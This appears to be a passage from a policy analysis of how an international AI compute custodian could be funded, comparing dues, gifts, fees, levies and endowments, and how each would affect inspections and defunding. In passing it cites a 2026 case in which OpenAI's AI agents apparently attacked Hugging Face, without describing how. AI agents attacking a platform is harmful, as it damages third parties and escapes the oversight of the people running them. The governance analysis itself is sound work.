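The resolution also encourages gifts from governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations. AI companies can therefore help pay for a panel that assesses the effects of their products. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) had no disclosure rule for these gifts. A later draft (United Nations, 2025) added that contributions must be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and the final text kept this wording. Disclosure lets outsiders notice a conflict of interest, but the resolution doesn't limit one donor's share or forbid earmarks. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* similarly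 warns that technology industry sponsors of other AI funds the UN is considering might gain political influence through their funding.

The panel members' terms run until February 2029, according to Minkara, but the General Assembly may decide during the session that opens in September 2027 whether to continue the panel.

A panel that writes reports may manage with borrowed staff and gifts, since a late report does little harm. A custodian funded the same way would have to inspect data centres while relying on gifts from the companies that own them.

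### What a custodian might cost

The budget below is an illustration based on assumptions, not an estimate from any of the proposals. One assumption is that members have gathered their large chip clusters into 200 declared sites.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | 500 people, enough to keep two on duty at all hours at the 50 largest sites | $125 million |
| Visiting inspectors | 200 people, who visit the other 150 sites every month | $50 million |
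| Travel | 1,800 visits at $20,000 each | $36 million |
| Engineers and analysts | 300 people at $350,000 each | $105 million |
| Lawyers, security and administration | 200 people at $200,000 each | $40 million |
| Secure monitoring hardware | $5 million for each site, replaced every five years | $200 million |
| Computing for tests and investigations | 100 cases at $400,000 each | $40 million |
| Total | 1,200 staff | $596 million |

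Each inspector costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and housing. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five people, because inspectors also need weekends, leave and training.

The figure for investigations comes from a 2026 case in which METR, an independent evaluator, investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

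A budget of $596 million is about three times what IAEA members pay in dues for nuclear inspections. It is about seven times the $84 million a year that IFP, an American think tank, recommends as a minimum for the US government's AI standards centre.

The hardware is the least certain item because the technology is unfinished. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. If the hardware cost $25 million a site, the total would rise to about $1.4 billion. If no hardware worked and the custodian instead kept ten inspectors on duty at each of the 200 sites, it would need 10,000 inspectors and about $2.7 billion a year.

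Even that is little compared with what the industry spends. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned roughly $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on data centres and the equipment inside them. The illustrative budget is about 0.09% of that, and the most expensive version is about 0.4%. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 H100 chips for one data centre would cost about $3.1 billion, enough to run the custodian for five years on the illustrative budget.

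Governments could therefore easily afford a custodian. If every UN member except the United States and China shared the $596 million according to the UN scale, Japan would pay the most, about $71 million. But without those two countries, the custodian would have no right to enter most of the data centres that matter, and the other members could not buy that access with higher dues.

Financing the custodian's launch would be harder than covering its annual budget. Scher and colleagues propose giving governments 120 days to find their large clusters and move them into declared facilities. The custodian would need hundreds of trained inspectors by then, probably before its first dues arrived. The IAEA's fuel bank, a much simpler project, opened 13 years after the first offer of money.

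### Five designs under five kinds of pressure

No custodian has faced these pressures, so the results below are inferences from what happened to other organizations. The dues follow the UN scale. The fees come from companies that apply to train a model. The levy is a yearly charge that the owner of each large cluster pays directly to the custodian. The endowment is money that donors have already given.

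For fees and the levy, the largest payer is a company, so the column on leaving shows what happens when that company's home country quits the treaty.

| Design | Largest payer stops | Largest payer funds only work it favours | Largest payer's country leaves | Host freezes accounts | AI industry slumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | Loses 22% | Loses whatever the payer withholds | Loses 22% permanently | Cannot pay staff | Little direct effect |
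| Earmarked gifts | Could lose 40% or more, with no debt to collect | Inspections follow the donor's wishes | Gifts may stop or gain new conditions | Cannot pay staff | Gifts from companies shrink |
| Approval fees | Loses roughly 10–20% | Payer cannot choose the work, but can delay applying | Loses all fees from that country | Cannot pay staff | Income collapses |
| Levy on installed chips | Loses that company's share until a court or government collects it | Payer cannot choose the work | May lose more than half | Cannot pay staff | Income falls slowly |
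| Endowment | No effect | No effect | Keeps the money | Loses access to whatever the host's banks hold | Depends on the investments |

Dues would leave the custodian financially dependent on one or two governments. Earmarked gifts would be worse on almost every test, since donors could also choose which countries the custodian inspected.

A levy protects the custodian from one government's late payment but makes it more dependent on a few countries. If American companies owned 60% of the chips, an American exit would remove 60% of the levy, compared with 22% of the dues. The custodian would also have far fewer sites to inspect, so its budget might still be enough. Losing access to those companies' data centres would do more harm than losing the money.

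A levy on installed chips would give the custodian steadier income in a slump than a levy on new chips. If the custodian taxed new chips and companies cut their purchases by 60%, its income would fall from $596 million to $238 million, although the existing chips would still need monitoring. The Adaptation Fund's share of carbon credits illustrates the risk of depending on a volatile market. Income from a levy on installed chips would fall only as owners retired them. If members had declared computing power equal to 20 million H100s, raising $596 million would require a charge of about $30 a year for each H100, or a thousandth of its 2025 price.

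An endowment would best protect the custodian from pressure by its funders, but it requires the most money upfront. At a 3% return after inflation, the custodian would need an endowment of about $20 billion. That equals about 11 days of the four American companies' planned capital spending, but governments have never given an inspectorate anything close to it. Donors would also have great leverage, though only once, when they negotiated the rules attached to the money.

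Where a custodian keeps its money is the only thing that helps much against a freeze. Host governments normally promise not to touch an international organization's property, but its banks may still stop payments if they fear sanctions from another country. In early 2025 the International Criminal Court in The Hague paid its staff three months in advance because it expected American sanctions. A custodian with six months of cash spread evenly over three countries could lose access to the cash in one country and still operate for four months.

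### Fees that reward approval

Approval fees have the advantage of charging the companies that create the work, but there are very few of these companies. Belfield expects regulation to concentrate on five to ten of them, each capable of a frontier training run only once or twice a year, which means between 5 and 20 applications a year. To raise $596 million, the custodian would have to charge between $30 million and $119 million per application.

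Suppose the custodian expects 12 applications and charges about $50 million for each approval. If it refuses two, it loses $99 million, as much as it pays 400 inspectors in a year. This could affect decisions even if nobody offers a bribe, because the director would know during every difficult case that a refusal might mean dismissing staff.

The custodian could charge a fee for every application, whether or not it approves the request. The US Food and Drug Administration does this with new drugs and still refuses some of them. But the FDA has many more applicants and also receives money from Congress. A company that made two of the custodian's 12 applications would supply a sixth of the custodian's income and could threaten to postpone its next training run. The custodian might also profit from rejecting applications over small faults, if companies had to pay again to resubmit them.

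A more serious problem is that approval fees would give the custodian a financial interest in continued training. If evidence suggested that all large runs should stop for five years, its staff would lose their income by recommending a halt. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and approval fees could not pay for the inspectors who enforced it.

Inspectors already depend in smaller ways on the companies they inspect. OpenAI supplied the $400,000 of model access for METR's investigation for free, and the model came from the same family as those involved in the attack. An investigator with its own budget could have chosen its tools without asking OpenAI, though this doesn't show that METR softened its findings. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing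 power and that outside auditors check the reports. If each company chose and paid its own auditor, the auditors would also depend on the companies they check, and a strict one could lose its contract.

To keep payment separate from decisions, the custodian could charge owners a fixed yearly levy based on the chips they hold, even in years when they train nothing. A separate office could collect the money, so that staff who judge applications would neither gain from an approval nor lose from a refusal.

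### If the money runs out

If the custodian cannot pay its inspectors and they stop work, the treaty could either forbid new training runs until they return or let companies go ahead without approval. Members need to choose between these rules in advance, because the choice determines who would gain from withholding the custodian's funding. This argument rests on incentives, since there is no experience to draw on.

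If control over compute lapses, governments and companies that want to train AI without supervision will benefit, and they may well include the custodian's largest contributors. A government could free its own industry from supervision by missing a payment, without having to leave the treaty or publicly defend leaving it.

If approvals stop, a government that doesn't pay holds up its own companies, which have a good reason to lobby for payment. But the stoppage also helps whoever is ahead at the time. For example, an American company might have just finished training the world's best model when a Chinese rival applies to train a better one. If the United States withholds its dues and the custodian closes for six months, the rival loses six months, although nobody has found anything wrong with its application. Governments that want to end all large training would also gain.

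Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, work would mostly stop if the custodian lacked the money to operate, because no monitored run can start without written approval and chip factories must halt production wherever monitoring is not in place. Withholding money from this custodian would give the United States or China little extra power to block a rival, because either country's inspectors can already refuse any run. Those inspectors might be paid by their own governments, like the experts that governments lend to the IAEA, in which case a government could also halt approvals by recalling them. Withholding money would be more tempting if the custodian decided by majority vote, because it would give a large contributor a veto that the treaty had denied it.

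A ban on new runs might also fail in practice, because the chips would still be in their owners' buildings and nothing physical would stop a company from using them after the inspectors left. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. Without inspectors, each government would have reason to suspect its rivals of training in secret and to let its own companies do the same.

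The custodian could enforce the ban with chips that stop training unless it regularly renews their permission. Scher and colleagues, citing earlier research, estimate that reliable controls of this kind are two to five years away. Even then, the rule should cover only new training. If a budget dispute shut down AI systems that hospitals and banks rely on, governments would probably override the custodian within days.

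One suggestion, which is not part of these proposals, is that the custodian stop accepting applications from companies based in a country whose government is 90 days late in paying, while still accepting everyone else's. Arrears from the United States or China would then delay only that country's own companies. Childers hoped to create similar pressure when he proposed that the UN stop buying from firms in countries that withheld their dues. A full one-year reserve could replace a missing 22% contribution for about four and a half years, so inspections could continue everywhere.

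This rule would punish companies that had done nothing wrong, and an angry government might leave the treaty. But a government could no longer withhold dues to free its own companies or freeze those of its rivals.

### Should anyone be able to defund it?

A custodian with a large endowment and a say over every major training run would be very powerful. Its officials could set limits too low, favour one country's companies, or misuse the code and data that applicants had to show them. Legislatures have long restrained governments by refusing them money, and the UN created its inspector general in 1994 after the US Congress withheld some of the country's dues. If nobody can defund the custodian, its members can't correct it this way. This objection is serious because a custodian is meant to keep a dangerous technology from giving a few people too much power.

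Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their proposal, such as monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. That is a reason to have a custodian, but it doesn't establish whether funders should be able to cut off its money.

Defunding is a poor tool for correcting an AI compute custodian. One large payer can cut funding alone, for any reason, including anger over a justified refusal. The cut also takes money from inspections, while the official responsible for the abuse may keep their job. Members could target abuse more precisely with audits and dismissals. Outside auditors could re-examine a random tenth of each year's approvals and refusals and publish the results. An independent tribunal could hear appeals from companies, and members could dismiss the director by a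 large majority.

A powerful member can also misuse dismissal. In April 2002 the members of the OPCW removed its first director-general, José Bustani, after an American campaign that accused him of mismanagement. Bustani maintained that the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have opened the country to his inspectors. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. If abstentions had counted, the 48 votes would have been just under half of the total. A custodian could therefore require a published finding of misconduct before any vote on dismissal, and the support of two-thirds of all its members to pass it.

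Governments can also steer an agency without changing its budget or director. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had received requests to report informally to a White House office. A secure income would not have prevented those requests. The custodian would need rules on whom its staff may report to, and auditors who could check staff contacts with governments.

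Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly to help set the pace of AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. It could review the custodian's limits without having a permit at stake. It would also need funding, and would face the same risks as the custodian if that funding came from a few governments or companies.

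Members could also keep some control over the money by giving the custodian an endowment that runs out. At a 3% return, about $8.9 billion would pay for the illustrative budget for 20 years, less than half what a permanent endowment would cost. No member could cut off the money during a permit dispute, but the custodian would have to persuade its members to renew its funding before the 20 years ended.
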